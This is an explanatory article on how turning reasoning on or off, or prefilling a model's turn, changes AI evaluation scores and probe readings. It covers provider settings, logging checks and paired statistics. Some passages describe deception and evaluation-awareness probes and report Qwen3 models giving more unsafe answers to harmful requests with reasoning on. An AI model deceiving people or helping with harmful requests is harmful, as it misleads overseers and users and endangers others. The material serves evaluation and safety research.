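# How Turning Reasoning On or Off, or Prefilling It, Changes the Results of AI Evaluations

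## Reasoning modes, prefilled text and probes

An evaluation of a language model records what the model does under stated conditions, for example whether it solves a problem, whether it admits to a lie, or how it describes itself. One of those conditions is whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a practice that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made common in 2024 and 2025. This written reasoning is called a reasoning trace, or chain-of-thought.

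Many later models are hybrids, which use the same weights (the numbers learned in training) whether they write a reasoning trace before answering or answer immediately with reasoning off. Testers can also write part of the model's side of the conversation and let the model continue from there. Any of these choices can change both the model's answers and what researchers measure inside the network, even though the weights stay the same.

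### Tokens, templates and markers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole output o₁, o₂, …, o_T after a prompt x is therefore a product, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, write in the standard form:

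P(o | x) = P(o₁ | x) · P(o₂ | x, o₁) · … · P(o_T | x, o₁, …, o_T₋₁)

In the formula, each token depends on all the tokens before it, regardless of who wrote them, which is why a tester can put words into the model's turn.

As it makes each prediction, the network also computes activations, a long list of numbers at every layer for every token. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, computes 2,560 numbers per token at each of its 36 layers. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it.

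A model receives a conversation as a single string of tokens. The chat template is the code that builds this string from a list of messages, adding markers that open and close each turn. Reasoning models have two more markers, which open and close the reasoning trace, and whatever follows the closing marker counts as the answer.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how its developers built a hybrid model. They first trained it to reason at length, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with full traces and examples with empty traces that kept their markers. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, shows the two resulting inputs side by side. With reasoning on, the input ends where the model's turn begins. With reasoning off, the template adds an opening marker, blank space and a closing marker, leaving the tokens of the user's question unchanged.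 Qwen3 therefore turns reasoning off by prefilling an empty trace, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) also describes.

According to *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), the templates of two other hybrids, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, instead put the reasoning setting in the system turn, the block of standing instructions ahead of the user's message. The inputs for the two modes can therefore differ before the question begins, and so can the activations on the question's tokens. In Qwen3, those activations must be the same in both modes if the rest of the input matches.

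### Three quantities from one set of weights

Write x for the prompt, r for a reasoning trace and y for the answer. With reasoning off, an evaluator measures

P(y | x),

the chance of answer y given the prompt and an empty trace. Strictly speaking the empty trace belongs in the formula, since its markers are tokens like any others, but the usual notation leaves it out.

With reasoning on, the quantity is

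Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r).

The model samples a trace r with probability P(r | x) and then an answer given that trace. Many traces can end in the same answer, so the answer's total probability is a sum over all of them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, call this sum the marginal distribution and point out that it differs from the non-thinking probability. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses a separate symbol for it so that readers don't confuse the two.

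With a full prefill, where the tester supplies the whole trace r*, the quantity is

P(y | x, r*).

An example with invented numbers shows how much the three can differ. A tester asks a yes-or-no question, and with reasoning on, the model always writes one of two traces. It writes trace A in 70% of runs, and after A it answers "yes" with probability 0.2. It writes trace B in the other 30%, and after B it answers "yes" with probability 0.9. With reasoning off, it answers "yes" with probability 0.8.

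| What the tester runs | Working | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | given directly | 0.80 |
| Reasoning on | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Full prefill with trace A | given directly | 0.20 |
| Full prefill with trace B | given directly | 0.90 |

The reasoning-on figure is a weighted average, so it must lie between 0.20 and 0.90. The reasoning-off figure can fall outside that range because an empty trace is a different context; it was 0.80 here but could have been 0.05. A prefilled result can differ even more from the reasoning-on figure, because the tester might pick a trace C that the model would write once in a million runs. Trace C barely affects the weighted average, but it is the only trace used in the prefilled test. Evaluators therefore distinguish on-policy text, which the tested model sampled in that context, from off-policy text, which somebody wrote, edited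 or took from elsewhere.

A real model has far too many possible traces for anyone to compute the sum, so evaluators sample traces instead. Each run with reasoning on produces one trace and one answer. A hundred runs of the example question would estimate the 0.41 with a standard error of about five percentage points.

Two common shortcuts, greedy decoding and self-consistency, estimate something else. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so it follows one trace. If A and B differ at their first token, a greedy run takes A and answers "no" every time. Self-consistency, which samples many runs and reports the most frequent answer, would also report "no"; *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes it as a way to find the most likely answer under the marginal distribution. If "yes" is correct, the same model with reasoning on scores 41% on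 this question without these shortcuts and close to zero with either one.

### Four things that go by the name of reasoning

"With reasoning" can refer to at least four different set-ups, and they do not hold the same things constant.

| Set-up | Same weights? | Same prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Native switch of a hybrid model | Yes | Yes |
| Effort level | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt asking an ordinary model to deliberate | Yes | No |
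| Separately trained reasoning model | No | Possibly |

"Same prompt" here means that the tester's own words are the same, since the template may always add a few tokens. An effort level is a provider's setting for roughly how much a model should reason, without fixing the number of tokens. These settings are hard to compare between companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) lists a token cap at one provider, tiers at others and an on/off setting at another, and notes that the lowest tier does not always turn reasoning off.

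Asking an ordinary model to think step by step changes the prompt x, so any difference in the answers may come from the extra reasoning or from the prompt's extra words. Senthil Kumar's use of the native switch reduces that confound. The prompted reasoning also appears in the visible answer, not between trace markers. A hybrid model with reasoning off can reason in its visible answer without being asked. *HyperThink* (2026) notes that answers in this mode may still contain a step-by-step solution, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, found plenty of such reasoning in Qwen3's answers. Turning reasoning off therefore leaves the trace empty but does not guarantee that the answer contains no reasoning.

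Comparing a reasoning model with a separately trained chat model changes the most, because the two differ in their training and an evaluator cannot tell which part of that training produced a gap in scores. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) left Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash out of its paired comparison for this reason. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), an apparent harm from reasoning showed up only between separate models, and turning reasoning on within a single model never produced a significant drop.

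### Where a tester can place text

A prefill is text that the tester writes at the start of the model's turn for the model to continue. The tester can prefill just the opening of the reasoning trace and let the model write the rest, in which case the evaluation measures a narrower sum, over only the traces that begin with those words. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) reproduces a template that instead supplies the whole trace, which consists of the single sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and then closes it.

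A tester can also prefill the start of the answer, for instance with "The correct option is". With reasoning on, the answer starts after the marker that closes the reasoning, so the tester first needs a reasoning trace, which can be sampled from a model, written by hand or left empty.

The last place a tester can insert text is an earlier turn. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems spread over several turns and replaced one of the model's earlier replies with a wrong one. The planted reply becomes part of x. The model then starts a new reply rather than continuing the planted one, so the tester still has to choose whether reasoning is on or off for the next turn.

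A forced answer combines several of these techniques. The tester stops a reasoning trace at a chosen point and makes the model answer immediately. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) samples a full trace, cuts it after sentence i, appends the closing marker and a short answer prefix, and records the answer Aᵢ. Repeating this for every sentence gives a trajectory A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer after no reasoning. A₀ resembles the reasoning-off answer but may differ from it, because the answer prefix keeps the model from writing out any working first.

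Other groups force answers differently. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities of the four option letters instead of sampling one. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) sends the cut trace back in a new request and, depending on what the provider supports, either turns reasoning off for that request or closes the trace inside the model's turn. The Qwen3 developers insert a sentence about limited time before the closing marker. I would be wary of treating these results as interchangeable, because the methods create different contexts.

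### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its weaknesses. The recipe in Goel and colleagues' study is typical. They ran each model on clean and corrupted versions of the same problems and recorded the activations at every layer. For each layer they reduced a prompt to one vector a, taking either the activations at the last token or the average over all tokens. They then fitted a logistic regression:

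score = σ(w · (a − μ)/s + b)

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of each activation over the training examples, w and b are fitted parameters, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. They trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth, repeated this so that each fifth was the test set once, and kept the layer with the best average test result. The language model's weights stayed frozen.

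*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) builds its probe from the difference between average activations in testing and deployment contexts, rather than by regression. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that someone is testing it. Boppana and colleagues use a probe that learns which tokens of a long trace to weight most heavily, because ordinary linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance at their task.

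Training a probe often involves a prefill, too. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a deception probe by putting the same factual statement into the model's turn after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. They dropped the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not learn whether the statement turned out to be true.

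The usual score for a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negative cases above positive ones, as one of Natarajan and colleagues' probes did on one dataset, with 0.374. Balanced accuracy needs a threshold above which a case counts as positive. The documentation for `balanced_accuracy_score` in the Python library scikit-learn defines it as the average of the recall on each class, where recall is the share of that class's cases classified correctly.

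Changing the reasoning mode can change balanced accuracy without changing AUROC. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a probe gives two deceptive answers raw scores (before σ) of 3 and 1, and two honest answers raw scores of 2 and −1. The deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four possible deceptive-honest pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. With the threshold at 0, the probe flags both deceptive answers and one of the two honest ones, so balanced accuracy is also 0.75. If every score rises by 2 in the other reasoning mode, the order stays the same and AUROC is still 0.75, but both honest answers are now above the threshold, so balanced accuracy falls to 0.5.

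*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) prefers AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold, but acknowledges that a lie detector in real use would need a strict limit on false alarms. Performance can also depend on how the threshold is set. *Did you lie?* (2026) could reproduce an earlier deception probe's performance only by copying an apparent quirk in its code, which set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all samples instead of one score per sample.

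### Which quantity does a score describe?

The meaning of a reasoning model's reported accuracy depends on what the model's turn contained when sampling began. If the turn was empty or held only the marker that opens a trace, and the model then wrote a trace, the score describes the sum over traces. If the turn held an empty, closed trace, the score describes P(y | x). If it held a trace written by the tester, the score describes P(y | x, r*).

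Token limits make scores harder to interpret. If the test forces an answer whenever a trace runs too long, the score combines finished traces with cut-off ones, in proportions that depend on how hard the questions are. Wang, Xue and colleagues also report results separately for questions whose traces were cut off, because including the finished ones dilutes any difference between ways of answering. The number of runs per question and how the evaluator used them affect the score too, as the gap between 41% and zero in the example shows.

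For a probe, the reader also needs to know which tokens the activations came from. With reasoning on, a probe that averages over the whole response may cover 3,000 tokens of trace and 30 tokens of answer, so about 99% of its reading comes from the trace. The same probe reads only the answer when reasoning is off.

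## Setting the reasoning mode and checking that it took effect

An evaluator who runs an open-weight model can print the tokens the model receives and see whether the reasoning trace is empty, open or prefilled. An evaluator who uses a provider's API can only set a parameter and trust the provider to build the matching input. As of late 2026, several of the most capable models accept no parameter that turns reasoning off. With some models that do accept one, the reasoning appears elsewhere in the output.

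### The controls in late 2026

In the simplest case, Qwen3, setting the argument `enable_thinking` to false makes the chat template insert the empty trace. The same argument may do nothing on another model. Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models, warns that it has no effect on GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro always reason, and both default to the highest effort level. A script written for Qwen3 could therefore run GLM-5.3 at maximum reasoning effort while the script's configuration file lists reasoning as off.

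In OpenAI's API, developers turn reasoning off by setting the effort level to "none", which only some models accept. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept it, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, and OpenAI tells developers to send "low" instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page still lists "none" for that earlier model.

Leaving the setting out is risky because the default varies by model. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for the same parameter, lists "none" as the default for GPT-5.1 and "medium" for earlier models. A script that doesn't set effort would therefore test GPT-5 with reasoning on and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off.

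Google calls its settings thinking levels. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists "low" as the lowest level for Gemini 3.8 Flash and "minimal" as the lowest for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Even "minimal" may not turn thinking off completely. Docs.rs' *ThinkingLevel*, documentation for a third-party programming library, equates "minimal" with no thinking on most queries but adds that the model may still think a little on complex coding tasks. On a benchmark that mixes trivia with programming, thinking would then be off for some questions and on for others. A library's documentation is weak evidence of how Google's model behaves, but the token counts described below would show whether the model was thinking.

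Anthropic's current models use adaptive thinking, in which the model writes a trace for some requests and skips it for others. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the effort setting as soft guidance on how often and how deeply Claude reasons, and no level guarantees a trace. When a model works with tools, it can skip the trace on follow-up requests even at the two highest levels, "xhigh" and "max". Reasoning per request also tends to shrink as a conversation grows. For these models, "reasoning on" therefore means only that a trace may appear. In the notation of the previous section, the sum over traces includes the empty trace, with a probability that depends on the question.

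The lowest available settings, taken mostly from the pages above and from Anthropic's *Thinking*, look like this:

| Model | Lowest setting | Does it turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, run locally | `enable_thinking=False` | It leaves the trace empty |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | "none" | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | "low" | No |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | "minimal" | For most queries |
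| Gemini 3.8 Flash | "low" | No |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | "disabled" | Yes, at effort "high" or below |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | "between_tools" | Before the response, but notes between tool calls remain |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | effort "low" | No |

### What Claude Fable 5.2 rules out

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, requests that disable thinking or prefill the model's turn return a 400 (bad request) error. An instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept the previous version, Fable 5.1, from reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, it did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at "medium" effort or above, and the default is "high".

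Fable 5.2 also restricts changes to earlier turns. The API returns each trace in an encrypted thinking block, which the tester's program sends back with the next request so that the model can build on its earlier reasoning. On Fable 5.2, a block is valid only if the system prompt, tool list and messages before it are unchanged. If a tester rewrites the user's second message in a four-turn conversation with a trace in each turn, sending back the block from turn two, three or four produces another 400 error. The tester can tell the API to drop the failing blocks, but the model then continues without that reasoning.

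Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking* says the check exists because users who altered earlier parts of a conversation could make Claude write out its reasoning in readable form, even though the blocks are encrypted. That text could then help to train rival models. The check covers every account on Fable 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, so the same script on Opus 5.5 could return an error for one laboratory but not another. For requests sent through the OpenRouter gateway, enforcement on Fable 5.1 depends on which provider serves the request.

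The largest loss for outside evaluators is the ability to compare modes, because nobody can measure P(y | x) for Fable 5.2 through the public API. Running the model at "low" effort and keeping only the responses without a trace would give scores that are too high, because the model skips the trace mostly on simple requests, and so those responses would come from the easier test items.

Testers can also no longer prefill the model's turn. They cannot supply a trace, open one with chosen words, or force an answer partway through, so they cannot measure the trajectory A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ from the previous section. Pasting a trace into the user's message changes the prompt, and testers have no real trace to paste because Anthropic returns only a summary written by a different model. Asking the model to include its reasoning in the visible answer may trigger a refusal labelled `reasoning_extraction`.

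A tester can still write a conversation by hand, without thinking blocks, and plant a wrong answer in one of the model's earlier turns, as Goel and colleagues did. But the tester can no longer change an early message halfway through a task and leave the model's later reasoning in place, which would be the natural way to test whether a model notices that someone has tampered with the conversation.

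Replication is also harder because thinking blocks from Fable 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. If a second laboratory replays the first laboratory's saved transcripts from an unlinked account, the API drops the blocks without returning an error, and the replication runs without the earlier reasoning.

Older Claude models allow only some of these tests. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 still accept "disabled", so evaluators can compare each model with reasoning on and off. Anthropic has rejected prefills on every model since the 4.6 generation, and earlier models accept them only with reasoning off, so no public Claude model allows its reasoning to be prefilled. These restrictions apply to the API, so Anthropic can presumably still run all of these tests itself.

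### When "off" still leaves reasoning

Switching reasoning off can work exactly as documented and still leave plenty of reasoning in the output. Wang, Yang and colleagues found this in Qwen3's answers in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. They tested Qwen3-8B on AIME24, the 2024 questions of an American mathematics competition. The model scored 63% and used 11,394 tokens on average with reasoning on, compared with 24% and 4,062 tokens with it off.

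An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only a few tokens to write. Nearly all of the 4,062 tokens must have been other text, which on competition mathematics is mostly working. So the 39-point gap is between a long reasoning trace and shorter reasoning in the visible answer. Without any working, the score would probably be lower than 24%, but this comparison doesn't show by how much.

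Researchers have studied this tendency, which they call Thinking Inertia, using three metrics and human annotation. The annotation is worthwhile because token counts can't distinguish working from a long explanation that follows the answer. Work on "Thinking Leakage" found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, makes reasoning leak into the no-think mode. A plausible explanation is that answers with some working are right more often, so the training rewards working wherever the model puts it. If so, an evaluator who compares two checkpoints with reasoning off may mistake a gain from longer answers for better direct recall.

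Closed models have similar problems. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* reports that Claude Opus 5, with thinking disabled, occasionally writes internal tags or a tool call into its visible text, and that system prompts forbidding reasoning make the tags more frequent. A tool call written as text never runs, so an agent evaluation would count the task as failed even if the model had picked the right action. According to Docker, older OpenAI reasoning models always reason internally, even when a developer sets the thinking budget in Docker's agent software to "none".

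The opposite failure, in which turning reasoning on produces none, is easier to miss because nothing looks wrong. If a tester changes the thinking setting between a Claude tool call and its result, the API silently disables thinking for that request. On models that let the tester force a particular tool call, the forced response starts with the call and has no reasoning trace. The Claude API also accepts a header for reasoning between tool calls on any model but ignores it on models without the feature, so, as Anthropic's *Extended thinking* notes, an accepted setting may have no effect.

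### What else changes with the switch

Sampling settings often differ between modes. Qwen3's developers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0.6 with reasoning on and 0.7 with it off. They also used different cut-offs for unlikely tokens. On older Claude models, under API versions before October 21, 2026, a tester can set the temperature only when reasoning is off, so a run at temperature 0 can't be repeated at the same temperature with reasoning on. Newer Claude models accept only the default temperature in both modes, which removes the mismatch.

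When reasoning is on in the GPT-6 family, OpenAI does not let evaluators set the temperature or request log probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each token. On GPT-6 Luna, an evaluator could read the probability of "yes" directly with reasoning off, but would have to estimate it from repeated samples with reasoning on, so the two numbers would have different kinds of error.

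The same token limit is more restrictive with reasoning on, because the trace and the answer both count toward it. In the AIME24 test, the average Qwen3-8B output would fit within 8,000 tokens with reasoning off but not with reasoning on. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start out. An evaluator who kept an old limit of, say, 4,096 tokens would mostly be measuring how often the model reaches the limit.

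Changing the reasoning setting may also change the prompt. Anthropic writes the thinking configuration and effort level into the prompt, so the model receives different text at different effort levels even if the tester's words are the same. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna call functions through OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface only when reasoning is set to "none", so developers who want reasoning with tools have to use the newer Responses interface. With thinking off, Claude Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the request also asks for output in JSON, a structured data format.

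In multi-turn conversations, the reasoning mode also affects what is in the model's context. Recent Claude models keep the reasoning traces from all earlier turns by default. Haiku 4.5 and several older models keep only those from the current turn. For GPT-5.6 and later OpenAI models, OpenRouter documents a setting for keeping traces from all turns or only the current one. By the tenth question of an interview, a model that keeps all its traces may have nine earlier ones in context, while the same model with reasoning off has none. A difference in the tenth answer could therefore come from the reasoning on that question or from the text already in context.

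### The checks, in order

Before the main run, evaluators can try a few dozen items in each mode, starting with a check of the rendered prompt. For an open-weight model, they can save the full string the template produces with reasoning on and with it off, then compare the two character by character. In Qwen3, the only difference should be the empty trace at the end. If the strings are identical, the template did not apply the switch. Evaluators should report any other difference, such as a changed system turn, when they describe the test.

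Providers with closed models do not show this string. The nearest substitute is a record of the complete request and response for every call, with the model's exact name, the API version and every setting that affects reasoning, including those left at their defaults. For Claude, a program can first query the API to check whether a model accepts "disabled". Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date that feature to October 5. The test software's handling of 400 errors is also worth checking, because software that catches the error and retries without the rejected field would run Fable 5.2 at its default, "high", and file the result under "off".

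The next check is the number of reasoning tokens in each call, which Anthropic reports as `thinking_tokens`, OpenAI as `reasoning_tokens` and Google as `total_thought_tokens`. With reasoning off, every call should show zero. With reasoning on, the distribution and the share of zeros are more useful than the average, which can hide a large group of calls with no trace. Settings with the same label can also produce different amounts of reasoning across providers. In a comparison discussed later, mean reasoning tokens ranged from 33 to 2,639 across providers.

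OpenAI and Anthropic include reasoning tokens in their output counts, but Google does not. In OpenAI's sample response, the 1,186 output tokens include 1,024 reasoning tokens, which leaves 162 visible tokens. In Google's sample, the total of 530 tokens is the sum of 62 input, 171 output and 297 thought tokens, so the output figure excludes reasoning. Anyone who compares output tokens across the three providers without adjusting for this difference will overstate how much shorter Gemini's responses are.

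Other signs of reasoning are less reliable than the counts. Newer Claude models return thinking blocks with an empty text field by default, even though the trace exists and the tester is billed for it. Google attaches an encrypted signature to every thought step, even after minimal reasoning. Several Claude models put short progress notes for the user into thinking blocks between tool calls, so in an agent test a thinking block does not prove that the model reasoned.

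After checking the reasoning-token counts, evaluators should read the visible text before the final answer and count the tokens in it, up to where the answer first appears. A run with zero reasoning tokens and 3,000 visible tokens before a one-word answer still contains reasoning. Searching for phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" helps to find visible reasoning, but someone should also read a random sample from each mode and mark whether the text works towards the answer or merely explains it. If many responses in the off condition work towards the answer, the condition should be labelled "empty trace" rather than "no reasoning".

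The last check is to count truncated and empty outputs separately for each mode. Suppose a model with reasoning on answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and runs out of tokens on the other 20. Its score is 60% if the unfinished runs count as wrong and 75% if the evaluator drops them. Dropping them inflates the score, because harder questions tend to have longer traces. If the budget allows, it is better to raise the token limit and rerun both modes.

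Each failure leaves a recognisable pattern in the logs:

| What the log contains | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A 400 error naming `thinking.type.disabled` | The model does not accept this way of turning reasoning off |
| Reasoning set to off, but reasoning tokens above zero | The lowest level is not off, or the software ignored the setting |
| Reasoning set to on, zero reasoning tokens and no thinking block | The model skipped the trace, the tester forced a tool call, or the setting changed mid-turn |
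| Reasoning tokens above zero, but an empty `thinking` field | The provider hid the text of a real trace |
| Zero reasoning tokens and a long passage before a short answer | The model reasoned in its visible answer |
| A tool call or internal tag in ordinary text | Output leaked with thinking disabled, as on Claude Opus 5 |
| `stop_reason: "max_tokens"` (Anthropic) or status `incomplete` (OpenAI, Google), with little or no answer | The trace used up the token limit |
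| A successful call with a dropped block under `input_transformations` | Claude answered without some of its earlier reasoning |

The dropped-block entry appears only if the tester sends an optional header with the request, so a multi-turn test on Claude should include that header from the start. Calls in which the model skipped its trace are not failed calls. They should stay in the "on" condition, because deleting them would remove mostly easy questions and lower the score. The tester should report the share of such calls beside the result.

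## Comparing a model with itself, reasoning on and off

Once the logs confirm that the switch worked, an evaluator can use a paired design, which changes only the reasoning setting and keeps the weights, items, prompts, sampling settings, token limit and judge the same. The evaluator then compares each item's results with reasoning on and off, instead of comparing two overall scores.

Pairing results by item makes small differences easier to detect, because an item that is hard in one mode tends to be hard in the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models scoring around 50%, an unpaired comparison can detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Pairing reduces that minimum to about 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

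It is easy to overlook that both modes should run on the same server instance and, if the judge is a language model, with the judge's own reasoning setting fixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that scores for an unmodified Qwen3.5-9B differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges with and without thinking, and found that the thinking judge alone was right on 16.6% of the reasoning examples and the non-thinking judge alone on 1.7%.

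### Why the average is not enough

Tencent's Hunyuan-7B passed 63.4% of 541 instruction-following prompts both with reasoning off and with it on. Senthil Kumar compared the prompts one by one and found that 11.8% went from fail to pass when reasoning was on, while 11.6% went from pass to fail. Across nine Qwen3 and Hunyuan models, between 10% and 24% of prompts changed result, although no model's average changed by more than 3.5 points.

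At least some of these changes followed a pattern. In Qwen3, reasoning raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on instructions that require planning across the whole answer, such as counting or coordinating its parts. It lowered the pass rate by 8.5 points on instructions that a single stray character can break. Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason to doubt the pattern, but reasoning then raised the pass rate on the first group and lowered it on the second in all four Hunyuan models.

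### A worked example

Suppose that an evaluator asks a model 500 questions that tempt it to lie, once in each mode, and gets these invented results:

| | Honest with reasoning on | Dishonest with reasoning on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with reasoning off | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Dishonest with reasoning off | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 330 | 170 | 500 |

Honesty rises from 60% to 66%, a net change of 6 points. The result changes on 90 of the 500 items, a flip rate of 18%.

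McNemar's test checks whether the net change could be chance. It ignores the 410 items with the same result in both modes, since they favour neither. If reasoning had no net effect, each of the 90 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b = 60 flips towards honesty and c = 30 away from it,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 30 / √90 = 3.16.

A split this uneven would happen by chance about twice in a thousand tries. The 95% interval for the net change, with n = 500 items, is

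(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which gives 6 ± 3.7 points, or about 2.3 to 9.7. An evaluator who had only the two totals, 300 and 330, would have to treat them as separate samples and would get an interval from about 0 to 12 points. For small numbers of flips, an exact version of the test replaces z with the coin-toss probabilities themselves.

### How many answers flip by chance

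Sampling alone could have flipped some of the 90 items. To find out how many, the evaluator needs a second run in the same mode. Suppose a repeat run with reasoning off flips 40 items, or 8%.

The repeat shows that much of the 18% could be ordinary variation. It does not weaken the evidence for the 6-point rise, because chance flips go in both directions and the interval above already allows for them. It does not identify which of the 90 items flipped by chance.

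It would be tempting to subtract 8% from 18% and report that reasoning changed the answers to 10% of the items. A little algebra shows why this is wrong. Let p be the chance that the model answers a given item honestly with reasoning off, and q the chance with reasoning on. Averaged over items, the expected flip rates are:

- between two runs with reasoning off: 2p(1 − p)
- between two runs with reasoning on: 2q(1 − q)
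- between the two modes: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average of the two same-mode rates from the rate between modes leaves the average of (p − q)². The evaluator therefore needs a repeat run with reasoning on as well. If 12% of items flip in that run, the chance baseline is 10% and the excess is 8 percentage points. If 26% flip, the baseline is 17% and the excess is only 1 point, which would mean that reasoning shifted many items slightly and few items a lot.

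The same excess can come from different numbers of changed items. An excess of 8% could come from 8% of items switching between always dishonest and always honest, or from 32% of items whose chance of an honest answer moved by 50 percentage points.

Repeating an evaluation with reasoning off doesn't reliably show how much its results would vary with reasoning on. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) found that a prompt asking GPT-4o to reason step by step at least doubled the disagreement between repeated runs, compared with the other prompts. The same kind of prompt barely raised it for GPT-OSS. Kaplan found less variation with reasoning on, because Qwen3.5-9B gave the desired answer to about 95% of questions on one topic, which left little room for its answers to vary.

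Kaplan's study is a good example to follow for this kind of check. Every configuration answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. Across 40 configurations, self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points between the two sets. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

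Flips also concentrate on questions where the model is undecided. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested whether models change their answers when a user disagrees with them by comparing each conversation with a copy without the user's objection. A mildly worded opposing opinion moved answers about 40 points more on moral questions where a model's own trial answers were split than on those where all 21 agreed. Even when all 21 answers match, the chance of the other answer could still be 13%, so a single repeat isn't enough to show that an item is stable.

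### Unsafe answers in Qwen3

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 with reasoning on and off at four sizes. Each model answered 1,636 harmful requests from two public test sets, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, once in each mode. All answers used greedy decoding, and within each size the weights, numerical precision and token limit stayed the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer gave substantive help with the request.

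| Size | Unsafe, reasoning off | Unsafe, reasoning on | Change on prompts answered in both modes (95% interval) | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 points (3.9 to 8.4) | < 0.001 |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 points (7.1 to 11.4) | < 0.001 |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 points (1.5 to 4.9) | < 0.001 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 points (0.1 to 3.4) | 0.0535 |

The two percentage columns have slightly different denominators. The 0.6B model answered all 1,636 prompts with reasoning off but only 1,607 with it on, because an answer is missing when the model never closes its reasoning trace. The 47.1% and 52.8% figures therefore cover slightly different sets of prompts. Latif and colleagues corrected for this by also comparing the two modes on only the prompts answered in both.

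The correction matters because the missing prompts were not a random sample. The published counts imply that, with reasoning off, the 0.6B model gave unsafe answers to 21 of the 29 prompts it later failed to finish (72%), compared with 47% of prompts overall. Dropping those 29 prompts from both conditions raises the estimated effect from 5.7 to 6.2 points.

For the 8B result, the reported figures imply that about 112 prompts went from safe to unsafe and about 84 went from unsafe to safe. About 12% of prompts therefore flipped, for a net change of 1.7 percentage points. The p-value means that if flips were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5.35% of the time, just above the conventional 5% threshold.

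The interval in the table just excludes zero, but the exact test just misses significance. Latif and colleagues computed the interval by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the prompts), and the two methods can disagree when a result is this close to the threshold. The 8B model gave more unsafe answers with reasoning on in this sample, but the evidence for a real increase is borderline.

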